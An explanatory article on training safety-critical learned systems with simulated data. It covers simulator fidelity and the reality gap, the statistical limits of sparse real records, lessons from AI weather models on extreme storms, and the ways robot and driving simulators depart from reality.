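# Simulated training data for safety-critical systems: simulator fidelity, scarce real records and failure in deployment

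## Why safety-critical systems are trained on simulated data

Simulated training data are the output of a computer model, such as computer-generated pictures of a street or temperature readings from a reactor fault that never happened. Engineers train software on such data when real records are too few or when collecting them would hurt someone. The practice is common in robotics and self-driving cars, and it is spreading in the nuclear industry, where engineers have long used simulation programs to study how accidents unfold. Researchers there now train neural networks to predict an accident's course, as *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) describes.

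Designers of a program that monitors a nuclear plant's instruments and identifies faults would like to train it on recordings of past accidents at that plant, but a plant that is still running has normally never had a serious one. The archive of PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University, suggests what they would have instead. For *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework for Identification of Non-Stationary Concurrent False Data* (2025), a study of forged sensor signals, researchers collected 265,000 seconds (about 74 hours) of operating data over about ten months. The data cover 33 ordinary runs of about an hour and a half each, and nine faster changes of power, mostly during startups and power increases. The researchers had to create their own examples of something going wrong. They spliced 70 seconds of neutron counts from a shutdown into two minutes of normal operation, so that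 the instruments appeared to show an emergency stop that had not happened.

Splicing works for a forged signal, but it cannot produce the readings of a coolant leak that the reactor never had. Engineers use a virtual plant to generate those. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics* (2025) describes how researchers use one to reproduce a real plant's behaviour under many conditions. In some of this work, they align the simulated data with real operating data, then use the result to detect and classify disturbances and estimate their locations.

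The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US science academies, defines a safety-critical system as an engineered system whose failure can physically harm people, property or the environment. Its examples include anti-lock brakes, ventilators, power-grid controls and reactor shutdown systems. A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Its policy is the part that maps what the system observes to what it does, such as mapping instrument readings to an alarm. A simulator is a program that imitates part of the world and produces data for training or testing.

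### What simulation offers

Developers have the least choice about using simulated data when real training would be dangerous. A robot can't be allowed to learn to scan patients by trial and error on patients, and the National Academies committee accepts that developers often have to simulate rare but dangerous situations for which real data are hard to collect. Sometimes only equipment is at risk. A legged robot learning to get up after a fall has to fall many times in training. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, simulated falls do not damage hardware, and an engineer can stage a slipping grasp a thousand times. Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, add that measurements are expensive and much operating data is confidential.

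Simulation is also faster than running a physical machine in real time, because a simulator can run thousands of copies at once. Isaac Gym, a robot simulator that keeps the physics and the learning on one graphics processor, runs 100 to 1,000 times faster than earlier setups, fast enough to train a four-legged robot to walk in minutes. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars have driven nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles on real roads and billions in simulation.

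Simulators can also label their data automatically. Much of machine learning needs the right answer attached to every example. For a photograph, a person has to draw a box around each pedestrian, and the boxes are sometimes inaccurate. In a simulated street, the program already contains each pedestrian's position. Simulators also contain quantities that a deployed system could never observe directly, such as the exact force between a gripper and a cup. Liu and David cite researchers who used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to produce automatically annotated images of fire hydrants and other objects that are rare in street photographs.

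Repeatability matters most to people who have to find out why something failed. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), considers exact repetition impossible with real robots because real conditions always vary a little. In a simulator, an engineer can return to the same instant, change only the friction of the floor, and see whether the robot still falls. However, *Physical AI* cautions that the result concerns the model, and holds for a real floor only once someone has checked the simulator against measurements. Simulation's other advantages also make data easier to get without making it accurate.

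### Accuracy and failure rates

Learned systems start out far less reliable than safety engineers require. The best image classifier cited by the National Academies committee, from a 2019 paper, was right on 97.0 per cent of ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. The committee gives an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, as a common baseline for a safety-critical system. George Pappas, the committee's chair, makes a similar point in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), where he says that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 per cent accuracy.

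The two numbers are in different units. The 97 per cent is a share of images, while the one in a billion is a target for a whole system, which aviation engineers usually state per hour of flight. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 in an hour, so a classifier that errs on 3 per cent of them makes about a thousand errors an hour. Most of those errors may have no effect, because the next picture or another sensor corrects them. Others persist, because the classifier mislabels the same odd object in every frame. Dividing one figure by the other therefore does not give the shortfall.

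The comparison does convey the scale of the problem, and the National Academies committee seems right to conclude that existing machine-learning methods will not close the gap alone and that engineers therefore have to design a system that stays safe when its learned part is wrong, for example by adding radar. Commercial aviation shows how safe such engineering can make a system. The committee puts the fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

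Thomas Dietterich, another member of the committee, said in a webinar reported by Frueh that machine-learning researchers have mostly cared about average accuracy, whereas safety engineers worry about the worst case. A program that reported "no accident" at every moment would have been right for all 265,000 seconds of the PUR-1 archive, but it would be useless. Ordinary training also favors common cases, because a learning method can lower its overall error by doing well on them at the expense of rare ones. The training and test data both need many rare cases, and the real archive does not have them.

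### Fidelity, the reality gap and the performance gap

Fidelity is how accurately a simulator reproduces stated properties of the real thing. The properties have to be stated because a driving simulator can reproduce lighting very well and still get braking wrong. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one. Aljalbout and colleagues divide it mainly into a dynamics part and a perception part. The dynamics part is the average difference between what the simulator and the world would each produce next, given situations and actions that occur in reality. The perception part is the same measure applied to what the sensors would register.

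The performance gap is the difference between how one policy performs in simulation and in reality. For a policy π it is

|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

where J is the policy's expected score on its task. The bars make it an absolute difference, so a simulator that is too pessimistic has a performance gap as well. And because π appears in the formula, one simulator can have a small performance gap for one policy and a large one for another. Aljalbout and colleagues hold that exact replication of the world is neither achievable in practice nor necessary, since a policy may be robust to the differences.

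A crude simulator can produce a policy that works. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained policies to steer a four-legged robot through buildings it had not seen. One type of simulator computed the motion of the legs and their contact with the ground 240 times a second. The other left out this physics and, once a second, moved the robot to where the commanded speed would have taken it. The team then tested the policies on a real robot, Boston Dynamics' Spot, in an office lobby, with 15 runs for each training condition. The policy from the crude simulator reached its goal every time, while policies from two simulators with full physics did so in 40 per cent and about 67 per cent of runs. The policy that reached 67 per cent had scored only 20 per cent in simulation, so it did nearly 50 points better on the real robot.

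Truong and colleagues give two explanations. The crude simulator ran so fast that its policy got ten times as much practice, and the other policies had fitted details of the simulated legs that the real legs did not share. But Spot has its own controller for walking, so the policy only had to choose a direction and a speed. The team expects that learning to walk, or to handle objects with fingers, would require simulating the physics. Fifteen runs is also a small sample.

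A simulator can produce realistic images and still train a policy that fails on a real robot. In *Task-Relevant Feature-Dynamics Fidelity Enables Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Qian, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a simulator that generates an ultrasound image for every position of a probe, and used it to train a policy that moves the probe towards a chosen view. On a real robot with an artificial abdomen, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 attempts at one such view. The team then deliberately distorted the simulator so that the anatomy shifted wrongly as the probe moved, while each individual image stayed as convincing as before. A standard score of image realism hardly changed, and policies trained in the distorted versions still succeeded in 99 or 100 of 100 simulated attempts. On the real robot, a distortion of about 4.5 millimetres did not reduce success, but success fell to 73 of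 100 attempts at 5 millimetres, 2 at 5.5 and none at 7.5.

A second experiment by Qian and colleagues gives stronger evidence that realistic images are not enough. They built a simulator entirely from real ultrasound images but made it return each image from slightly the wrong position. With an average displacement of 5 millimetres, the policy succeeded in all 100 simulated attempts but only 69 of 100 real ones.

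Greater simulator fidelity can still be worth the money. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran more than 10,000 trials on real robot arms and found that more realistic rendering and more realistic physics both improved real performance, though with diminishing returns. The most useful kind of fidelity depends on the task. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) describes a robot boat that collects floating waste. A better model of how the boat responds to motor commands helped more than a better model of sensor noise, but its developers warn against assuming the same priorities elsewhere.

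### Kinds of simulator

Simulators differ in how much they take from real records, and this largely decides what they can show that the records do not.

Physics codes use equations, such as those for heat, fluid flow or colliding bodies, to compute what happens next. They need real records mainly for inputs, such as masses and friction coefficients, and to check the results. A physics code can therefore simulate an accident that nobody has recorded, provided its equations cover the mechanism. According to *Physical AI*, when a code is wrong, an engineer can usually trace the error to a parameter, a missing mechanism or a numerical setting.

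In a game-engine world, designers build a three-dimensional scene largely by hand, and a graphics program turns it into camera images. CARLA, which runs on the Unreal Engine, is a well-known example in driving. Its vehicles, buildings and roads copy the scale and properties of real ones, and designers can stage any events they choose. However, *Point as Skeleton* (2026) notes that the images often look different from real camera data.

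Log replay plays a recorded drive or flight back to the software. The sensor data can be real, but the recorded world does not respond to what the software does. If a new policy brakes where the original driver did not, the car behind still moves as it did in the recording. *Cam2Sim* (2026), a tool that rebuilds recorded drives in CARLA, has a replay mode in which the vehicle follows its recorded path frame by frame. It also has a closed-loop mode, in which the driving software steers and its actions determine what it sees next.

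Reconstructed scenes are three-dimensional models of real places, computed from camera or lidar (laser-ranging) data, that software can render from new positions. The recording provides shape and appearance, but engineers still have to add weights, hinges and solid surfaces. The model can't show what the sensors didn't record, and Waymo reports that the picture breaks down when a simulated route strays too far from the original one. Training on looser variations of a scene can also work better than training on a close copy. In one experiment reported in *Physical AI*, robot policies trained in a single faithful copy of a scene succeeded 25 per cent of the time in the real scene, compared with 90 per cent for policies trained across a set of looser variations.

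World models are simulators that are themselves learned from data, usually video, and generate what happens next. They rely on recorded data far more than other kinds of simulator do. For *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), NVIDIA's engineers took a general video model and trained it further on about 21,500 hours of driving from 15 countries. Waymo built its world model on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. Waymo's model can generate a tornado or an elephant on the road, events that the company considers almost impossible to record at scale. The elephant's movement depends on patterns in video rather than on equations. According to *Physical AI*, errors in a learned simulator are spread across the whole network, so measurements on the real system become the main check. Developers also combine world models with other kinds of simulator. OmniDreams, for example, gets the positions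 of roads and vehicles from a separate simulation program and generates only what the cameras would see.

### Training and testing

Engineers use simulators both to train a policy and to test how the policy would perform once it is fixed. A flawed training simulator produces a worse policy, which a sound test can catch, but a flawed test simulator leads engineers to misjudge the policy, and they may not discover the mistake until there is an accident.

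When the same simulator generates both the training data and the test data, its errors can go unnoticed. Suppose a reactor code makes the pressure fall a few seconds too early after a pipe break, and a fault classifier learns to rely on the early fall. If an engineer then tests the classifier on a thousand new simulated breaks, it passes, because the same code makes the pressure fall early in all of them.

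One of the policies that Truong and colleagues trained with full physics in a simulator called Habitat reached its goal in 49.8 per cent of attempts there, but in only 22.3 per cent in another simulator, iGibson. The second test exposed a weakness that testing in Habitat alone would have hidden. However, both simulators use the same physics engine, Bullet, so a mistake in Bullet itself could have gone undetected in both.

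The National Academies committee recommends that a separate team verify the system, with its own data requirements and its own data. For a system trained in simulation, that separation means little if the second team draws its test cases from the first team's simulator, so at least some of the evidence has to come from real records, however few there are. Developers have a strong incentive to use one simulator throughout because a good one is expensive to build, and NVIDIA offers OmniDreams for both training and evaluating driving policies.

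## Working out what the real records can and cannot show

Engineers need the real records both to build the simulator and to test it. They can find out which events they will have to simulate, and which safety claims the records already support, by auditing the records before they start building.

### Auditing the record

The audit begins with a count of events, preferably grouped by cause rather than outcome. A car that hits a stopped lorry because low sun blinded its camera needs different training data from one that hits a lorry because its tyres slipped. Causes with only one or two recorded events deserve special attention, as do those that an experienced operator would expect but that don't appear in the records.

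The auditor then notes how each event got into the record. According to Frueh, Thomas Dietterich complains that training data are often a by-product of ordinary business, with little connection to the setting where the system will work. Reporting thresholds also affect which events are recorded. Google's self-driving cars had 11 crashes in about 1.3 million autonomous miles between 2009 and 2015, according to *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND. Seven of the crashes were too minor to warrant a report to the motor-vehicle department, so an archive with that threshold would contain only four.

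A comparison between two crash records can be misleading if they have different thresholds for reporting. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, which covers September 2014 to March 2017, gives one crash per 42,017 miles for self-driving test cars and one per 500,000 miles or so for conventional cars, which makes the test cars look about 12 times worse. But human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles of human driving, and an estimate of 382 once unreported crashes are included. The higher figure is about one crash per 260,000 miles, which cuts the ratio to about six. Some of the remaining difference may also come from bumps that human drivers would not have reported, since 60 per cent of the test cars' crashes were low-impact, at relative speeds below 10 miles per hour.

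Finally, the auditor lists what the record leaves out, including unreported events and near misses, which most organisations don't write down. Accidents that someone prevented are also missing. Most test cars carry a trained operator who takes over when a crash looks likely. Developers then work out what the car would have done alone, so the resulting entry depends on a model of the car. Similarly, if doctors always treat a dangerous symptom at once, most patients who have it recover, and a program that learns from the outcomes in hospital records may classify the symptom as harmless.

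### What a record without failures can show

Even a record with no failures in it puts an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose that each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of getting through N trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^N. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

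(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/N

Under the rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n independent runs, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its probability is about 3/n per run. The Purdue reactor's archive has 33 ordinary runs without an accident, so the upper bound is 3/33, or about 9 per cent per run. Engineers are confident that the true figure is far lower because they understand the reactor's physics, but the 33 runs alone cannot show this.

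Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to cars. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013 and 32,719 people died, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, a developer would have to drive them N = 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

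That is the best case, in which nobody dies during the test. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, rather than only set an upper limit on it, the developer has to run the cars until about 96 people have died. At the death rate for human drivers, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would need even more miles, because deaths would be less frequent.

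Less severe events are much easier to measure. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet's injury rate is no higher. Fleets have also grown since 2016, and Waymo reports nearly 200 million autonomous miles. Even if none of those miles had involved a death, the upper bound on the death rate would be about 1.5 per 100 million miles, which is still above the 2013 human rate.

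The calculation assumes that p stays the same and that the record contains every failure. Rewriting the software or moving to a snowier city may change p, so the developer can count the old miles in full only after showing that the change made no difference. Miles driven with an operator ready to take over reflect the performance of the car and the operator together. Because of these limits, developers combine real tests with simulated ones, which requires its own statistical methods.

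### The chance that the next event is of a new kind

The rule of three needs a failure that somebody has already thought of. An auditor also wants to know how much of the world is missing from the list of kinds. Alan Turing found a simple way to estimate this during his wartime work on codes, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a record has N events, and N₁ of them are the only one of their kind, then

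chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ N₁/N

If 40 of the 5,000 events in a record are each the only one of their kind, the Good–Turing estimate is that 0.8 per cent of future events (40/5,000), or about eight of the next thousand, would be of kinds that the record does not contain.

This works because each past event can be treated as if it were the next one. If we remove one event from the record, the other 4,999 include another of its kind unless it was the only one. Of the 5,000 events, 40 were the only one of their kind, so the next real event should have about a 40 in 5,000 chance of being of a kind not yet recorded.

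The formula assumes that events are independent draws from a fixed mix of kinds. Duplicate reports violate independence. If two cameras each generate a report of every incident, no kind appears only once and the estimate falls to zero, although the duplicates add no information. The estimate also depends on how finely the auditor sorts events, since "animal on road" may have hundreds of entries while "ostrich on road" has just one. It does not account for severity, so the missing 0.8 per cent could include the worst accidents.

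The assumption of a fixed mix fails when the world changes. Street incidents recorded before electric scooters went on sale could not show the chance of meeting one. The National Academies committee describes roads and hospitals as open worlds, in which new vehicles and new diseases keep appearing even while a system stays within its approved conditions. In such places the Good–Turing figure is probably too low. An auditor can check by computing it from the older half of the record and then finding what share of events in the newer half were of new kinds. If the formula gave 0.8 per cent and the actual share is 3 per cent, the mix is changing, and the auditor should put little trust in the estimate for next year.

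### Why rare events are hard to learn

Scarcity also interferes with training. A neural network learns through many small corrections. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, calculates how the network's parameters should change to improve the result for each one, and averages those changes. It then applies this average, called the gradient, as the correction.

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, analysed what happens to the gradient when only a tiny share ρ of the examples has any bearing on safety. In their model, the ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average. Each one still pushes the parameters in some direction, however, and the pushes cancel out only over a very large number of examples. The useful part of the gradient shrinks in proportion to ρ, while the noise does not. Comparing the ordinary gradient with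 one that keeps only the contributions of critical examples, Liu and Feng proved that

variance with all examples ≥ (1/ρ) × variance with critical examples only

provided that the typical size of a push does not depend on whether the example is critical. If one example in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times larger and the typical error at least a thousand times larger. With batches of 1,000 examples, about 999 batches in every 1,000 contain no critical event at all.

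Liu and Feng call the scarcity of safety-critical events in driving data the "curse of rarity". They say the imbalance in this data is often more than a million to one, while the usual rebalancing methods handle ratios below about a thousand to one. The problem gets worse as cars become safer, because there are fewer crashes to learn from.

One remedy is to train only on critical events, but developers must first decide which events are critical. In an earlier version of the article, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Liu and Feng argue that the network needs near misses as well as crashes, because it has to compare what worked with what failed. An organisation that discards its near-miss records therefore loses training data as well as statistics. Even within a crash recording, the minutes before another driver swerves may contain nothing useful. Developers can also produce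 more critical events artificially, for example through importance sampling, which makes a simulator generate them more often than they occur in reality and corrects for the difference afterwards.

Liu and Feng's result depends on the network learning almost nothing about dangerous examples from ordinary ones. If a network could learn about violent events from mild ones, the rarity of violent events would matter much less. Weather forecasting is a good field for testing whether it can, because the records are long and researchers can remove events from them.

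### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran the cleanest experiment of this kind in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They used FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats the step to forecast several days ahead. They trained it on data for 1979 to 2015 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

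The researchers prepared five versions of the training data. The first was complete. From the second, they removed every sample in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger cyclones have lower central pressure, so this removed nearly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones, along with a quarter of the samples. The third version, a control, lost a quarter of its samples at random but kept all the strong cyclones. Of the last two versions, one lost strong cyclones only in the North Atlantic and the other only in the Western Pacific. The researchers trained five networks on each version, 25 in all, and tested them on the 20 storms between 2018 and 2023 that reached Category 5 strength in ERA5, with pressures below 970 hectopascals.

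The networks trained on strong cyclones forecast the test storms fairly well, though they tended to underestimate the storms' strength. The control did about as well as the complete version, so having less data made little difference. Networks trained without strong cyclones failed. Their forecast storms stopped deepening at around 980 hectopascals, close to the limit of their training data. When the team started the forecast with a storm already stronger than any in the training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken.

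Such an error would have misled forecasters during Hurricane Lee in 2023, when winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a single day. Almost all of the 255 forecasts from the networks trained on complete data reached Category 5. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones stayed above 980 hectopascals for all five days. A forecaster relying on those networks would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm and had no sign that the forecasts were wrong.

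Routine checks of average accuracy would not have caught the fault. The networks trained without strong cyclones did as well as the others on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the paths of the Category 5 storms.

The tests between ocean basins went better. Networks trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean still predicted that every Category 5 storm there would intensify, and many of the forecast pressures were well below 970 hectopascals. For three of the 13 test storms in the Western Pacific, they did about as well as networks trained on complete data. They had learned something about strong cyclones from the other oceans. The training data for all the networks also included very low pressures from mid-latitude winter storms, but these did not help because those storms are physically different. Temperature contrasts drive them, whereas heat from condensing water drives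 tropical cyclones.

Sun and colleagues tested only one fairly old model and one type of event, because training 25 networks already took a lot of computation. They expect, but have not shown, that other weather models share the weakness.

A real storm gave a similar result with newer models. In April 2024 it dropped 60 millimetres of rain on the Dubai area in 12 hours, averaged over a box 100 kilometres wide. The highest such total for that area in the training data was 33 millimetres. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, had forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. The team suspected that the models had learned from similar storms elsewhere, so they trained GraphCast further on altered data in which no similar storm outside Dubai exceeded 30 millimetres in 12 hours. Its forecast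 for Dubai fell to just over 30 millimetres, although it still got the winds and pressures right.

Both experiments suggest that it is more useful for an auditor to ask whether the same mechanism has produced an equally strong event anywhere in the data than whether such an event has happened locally. A power company with no record of an ice storm in its own region may be able to use another region's records, if ice brings down lines in the same way. A precedent is not always enough, though. Sun and colleagues found that for five storms elsewhere with 90 to 100 millimetres of rain, GraphCast predicted only 30 to 60, even though its training data included a similar storm with 126. They attribute part of the shortfall to neural networks' tendency to smooth out small, intense features.

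### Record-breaking weather

Researchers disagree about whether current AI models handle record-breaking weather worse than physics-based ones. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared GraphCast and two other AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Their test for 2020 had about 163,000 cases of record heat, 33,000 of record cold and 53,000 of record wind, each counted at one place and time. Most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES on ordinary days, but HRES beat them on the records at almost every forecast range. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the old record, as if there were a soft limit on how extreme a forecast they could make.

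*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that the comparison was unfair. Those AI models were trained to minimise the average squared error, which is lowest when a model predicts the average of all the plausible outcomes. That average is nearly always milder than the extreme outcome. HRES computes one plausible outcome, which may be extreme. Wessel and colleagues instead compared sets of forecasts that cover a range of possible outcomes. They compared sets from two newer Google models, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast, with the European Centre's set of 50 physics-based forecasts.

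The AI models were clearly better than the physics-based models at forecasting record heat in 2022. Between 39 and 45 per cent of the records were hotter than every physics-based forecast, while 9 to 17 per cent were hotter than every forecast from WeatherNext 2, an AI model. The size of the advantage depended on which data the forecasts were checked against. Wessel and colleagues used two standard reconstructions of that year's weather, which contained about 623,000 and 796,000 cases of record heat, but only 317,000 cases appeared in both. The AI models tended to do best against the reconstruction they had been trained on. Their advantage was smaller against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations, where about half of the records were hotter than all of the AI forecasts and 62 to 63 per cent were hotter than all of the physics-based ones.

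The objection seems right about heat, and it removes much of the case for a general failure on extremes. A temperature can be a record for one place in one month and still be common a few hundred kilometres away, so the training data probably included similar heat from elsewhere. The objection does not overturn the cyclone experiment, because Sun and colleagues had removed strong cyclones in every part of the world from the training data. Wessel and colleagues themselves leave open whether AI models can forecast cyclones or extreme rain beyond the historical record.

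Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that in cyclone forecasts from 2025, the model behind WeatherNext 2 predicted position better than the physics-based set of forecasts for about 90 per cent of 41 storms, but underestimated peak winds. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather, an earlier AI model, beat physics-based models on typhoon tracks overall but not on the rare tracks with a sudden turn.

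Better records can close such a gap. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as global weather data. It forecast storm intensity better than HAFS, a specialised physics-based model, even though its input data were much coarser. A good record of cyclones mattered more for this task than a more detailed picture of the atmosphere. The team has run the model live since June 2025, and forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use it.

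### Warning of a nuclear attack

Some events have no real records at all. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that existing systems that warn of nuclear attack are partly automated, and that the United States is modernising the network they belong to, which raises the question of how far to use AI in it. Satellites and radars have recorded many real launches, from missile tests and space flights, so software can learn to recognise one. But nobody has recorded the run-up to a nuclear first strike, and *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) puts the amount of data on reliable signs of one at "zero".

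None of the methods above helps much here. Decades of monitoring without an attack put a limit on the false alarm rate, but they don't show how often the system would miss a real attack, because it has never faced one. The Good–Turing estimate has no events to count, and there has been no milder nuclear war elsewhere for a network to learn from.

*Agile, Antifragile, Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled, Command and Control* (2021), a paper on software for military command, concludes that simulation is the only source of training data for future high-intensity wars. It also warns that a detailed model of such a war would be very hard to validate and would probably give deceptive results. A simulated attack contains its designers' beliefs about how an enemy would behave, so a network trained on it will learn to recognise the attack they imagined.

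*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out the optimistic argument that AI might reduce both false alarms and missed attacks in warning systems. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) adds that faster analysis could give leaders more time to decide. Both also describe the danger of a false alarm. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a US policy group, argues that the lack of real data makes errors more likely. SIPRI (2024), a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists poor data among the factors that may slow the use of AI in nuclear forces.

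The best-known false alarm shows that a person can reason about an event without past examples. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the report passed the prescribed checks. According to bidt, a Bavarian research institute, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it false partly because he thought the Americans were unlikely to attack with only five missiles. He had no past attack to learn this from, so he reasoned from what an attack would be meant to achieve.

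Analysts mostly conclude that AI should assist in this work but not make the decision. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* holds that a learned system could at best flag unusual behaviour, without being able to determine whether it meant an attack. It also recommends that the display show what the sensors measured. Petrov's system reported a "launch" and a "missile strike" when it had detected only a flash. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* gives the lack of training data as one reason governments will not hand the decision to machines, along with laws such as Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025.

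## Building the simulator and finding where it departs from the world

The simulator that engineers build after auditing the records is an approximation at every level. Aljalbout and colleagues sort its departures from reality into four groups: dynamics (how things move), perception (what the sensors register), actuation (how commands become motion) and system design, which includes communication links and safety mechanisms. They give formulas for the first two:

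G_dyn = E₍s,a₎ [ D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) ) ]

G_perc = E₍s₎ [ D( O_sim(· | s) ‖ O_real(· | s) ) ]

s is the state of the world, such as the positions and speeds of all the cars on a road, and a is the action the policy takes. T(· | s, a) gives the probability of each next state, and O(· | s) gives the probability of each sensor reading. D is any measure of how much two probability distributions differ. E is the average over the states and actions that occur in reality.

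Because the gap is an average, a simulator can have a small gap and still be useless for rare events. Suppose D is 0.01 in ordinary driving and 5 in a skid, and one moment in 100,000 is part of a skid. Skids add only 0.00005 to the average, so correcting the simulator's errors in skids would barely change it. An engineer who cares about skids has to measure the gap for them separately, but skids are also where real measurements are scarcest.

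### Motion and contact

Most robot simulators treat solid parts as rigid. This takes much less computing, because the program can describe a rigid part by its position, orientation and speed, whereas it has to track the motion of many points on a flexible one. Real robot arms, however, flex under load, and their joints have some play. A policy trained only on rigid objects may behave unexpectedly when the robot handles a soft one.

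Contact is even harder to simulate. Real surfaces deform when they touch, their friction changes with speed, and they can alternate between sticking and slipping many times a second. To keep the simulation fast, programmers replace all this with a few contact points or stiff springs, and often replace complicated shapes with simple blocks. In deployment, the robot may then squeeze too hard or drop an object it held securely in simulation.

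Even a good equation gives wrong results if the values put into it are wrong. Friction, air resistance and weight distribution are difficult to measure and can change afterwards. Aljalbout and colleagues give overshooting and undershooting as the typical symptoms of a wrong value. For example, a robot heavier than its simulated copy takes longer to stop.

The computer also has to solve the equations in small time steps, which introduces errors of its own. Suppose a programmer simulates a weight that bounces on a spring once a second, using the simplest method, which holds the speed and the force constant during each step. If a step lasts h seconds, it multiplies the energy of the weight by

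1 + (2πh)²

A real weight on an ideal spring would gain no energy, but the simulated one gains about 48 per cent every second when the simulator takes 100 steps a second. Using 1,000 steps reduces the gain to about 4 per cent but takes ten times as much computation. Practical simulators use better methods, though they still trade accuracy against speed. Small errors of this kind add up, so a policy may perform well on short tasks and worse on long ones.

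### Sensors, motors and delays

Simulated cameras often omit lens flare and the distortion that occurs when a real camera records an image row by row. Simulated lidar usually leaves out some of the ways beams spread and different materials reflect them. A policy may therefore rely on features of the simulated images that real ones lack.

Programmers commonly simulate sensor noise by adding random errors that are independent from one reading to the next, because such errors are easy to generate. If a simulated distance sensor has independent errors of about 10 centimetres, averaging 25 readings reduces the error to about 2 centimetres, and a policy can learn to rely on that accuracy. But heat, rain or a shiny surface can push all 25 readings from a real sensor in the same direction, leaving the average still about 10 centimetres out.

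Simulated motors tend to respond immediately and in exact proportion to the command, whereas real ones lag and may not move at all when the command is very small. Manufacturers also build in filters and current limits that they don't let customers inspect, so the robot's developers can't copy them into the simulator. Battery voltage drops during hard acceleration, when the robot needs the most force. In deployment, these differences make movement jerky, late or unstable. Delay alone can be dangerous at speed, because a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 3 metres during an unmodelled delay of a tenth of a second.

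Developers often add safety mechanisms to the real machine, such as a separate program that slows a robot to a halt if it loses its radio link. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulations almost never include such mechanisms, so the policy has not been trained on cases where they override its commands.

### Wear, temperature and people

Simulators usually model a robot as if it were always new. On a real robot, gears wear down, joints loosen and motors lose performance as they heat up, so the robot gradually performs worse or starts to vibrate. A successful acceptance test on a new machine at room temperature is therefore weak evidence of how that machine will perform after a year of use.

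Simulators simplify people more than anything else. Simulated pedestrians typically follow fixed paths and have a few basic reactions, because nobody has good equations for someone who changes their mind halfway across a road. If simulated pedestrians always step back from an approaching car, a policy can learn to keep going.

### Replayed, reconstructed and generated worlds

Simulators built from recordings avoid some of these errors, particularly in appearance, but they have others of their own.

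The traffic in a log replay doesn't react, so a test can end in a crash that wouldn't happen on a real road. Suppose a recorded car was following 20 metres behind the test car at the same speed. The new policy brakes at 3 metres per second squared for a cyclist whom the original driver ignored. The recorded car keeps its speed and hits the test car after about 3.7 seconds, although a real driver would have braked. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, calls such a result a false alarm and warns that engineers may waste time fixing a defect that exists only in the simulator.

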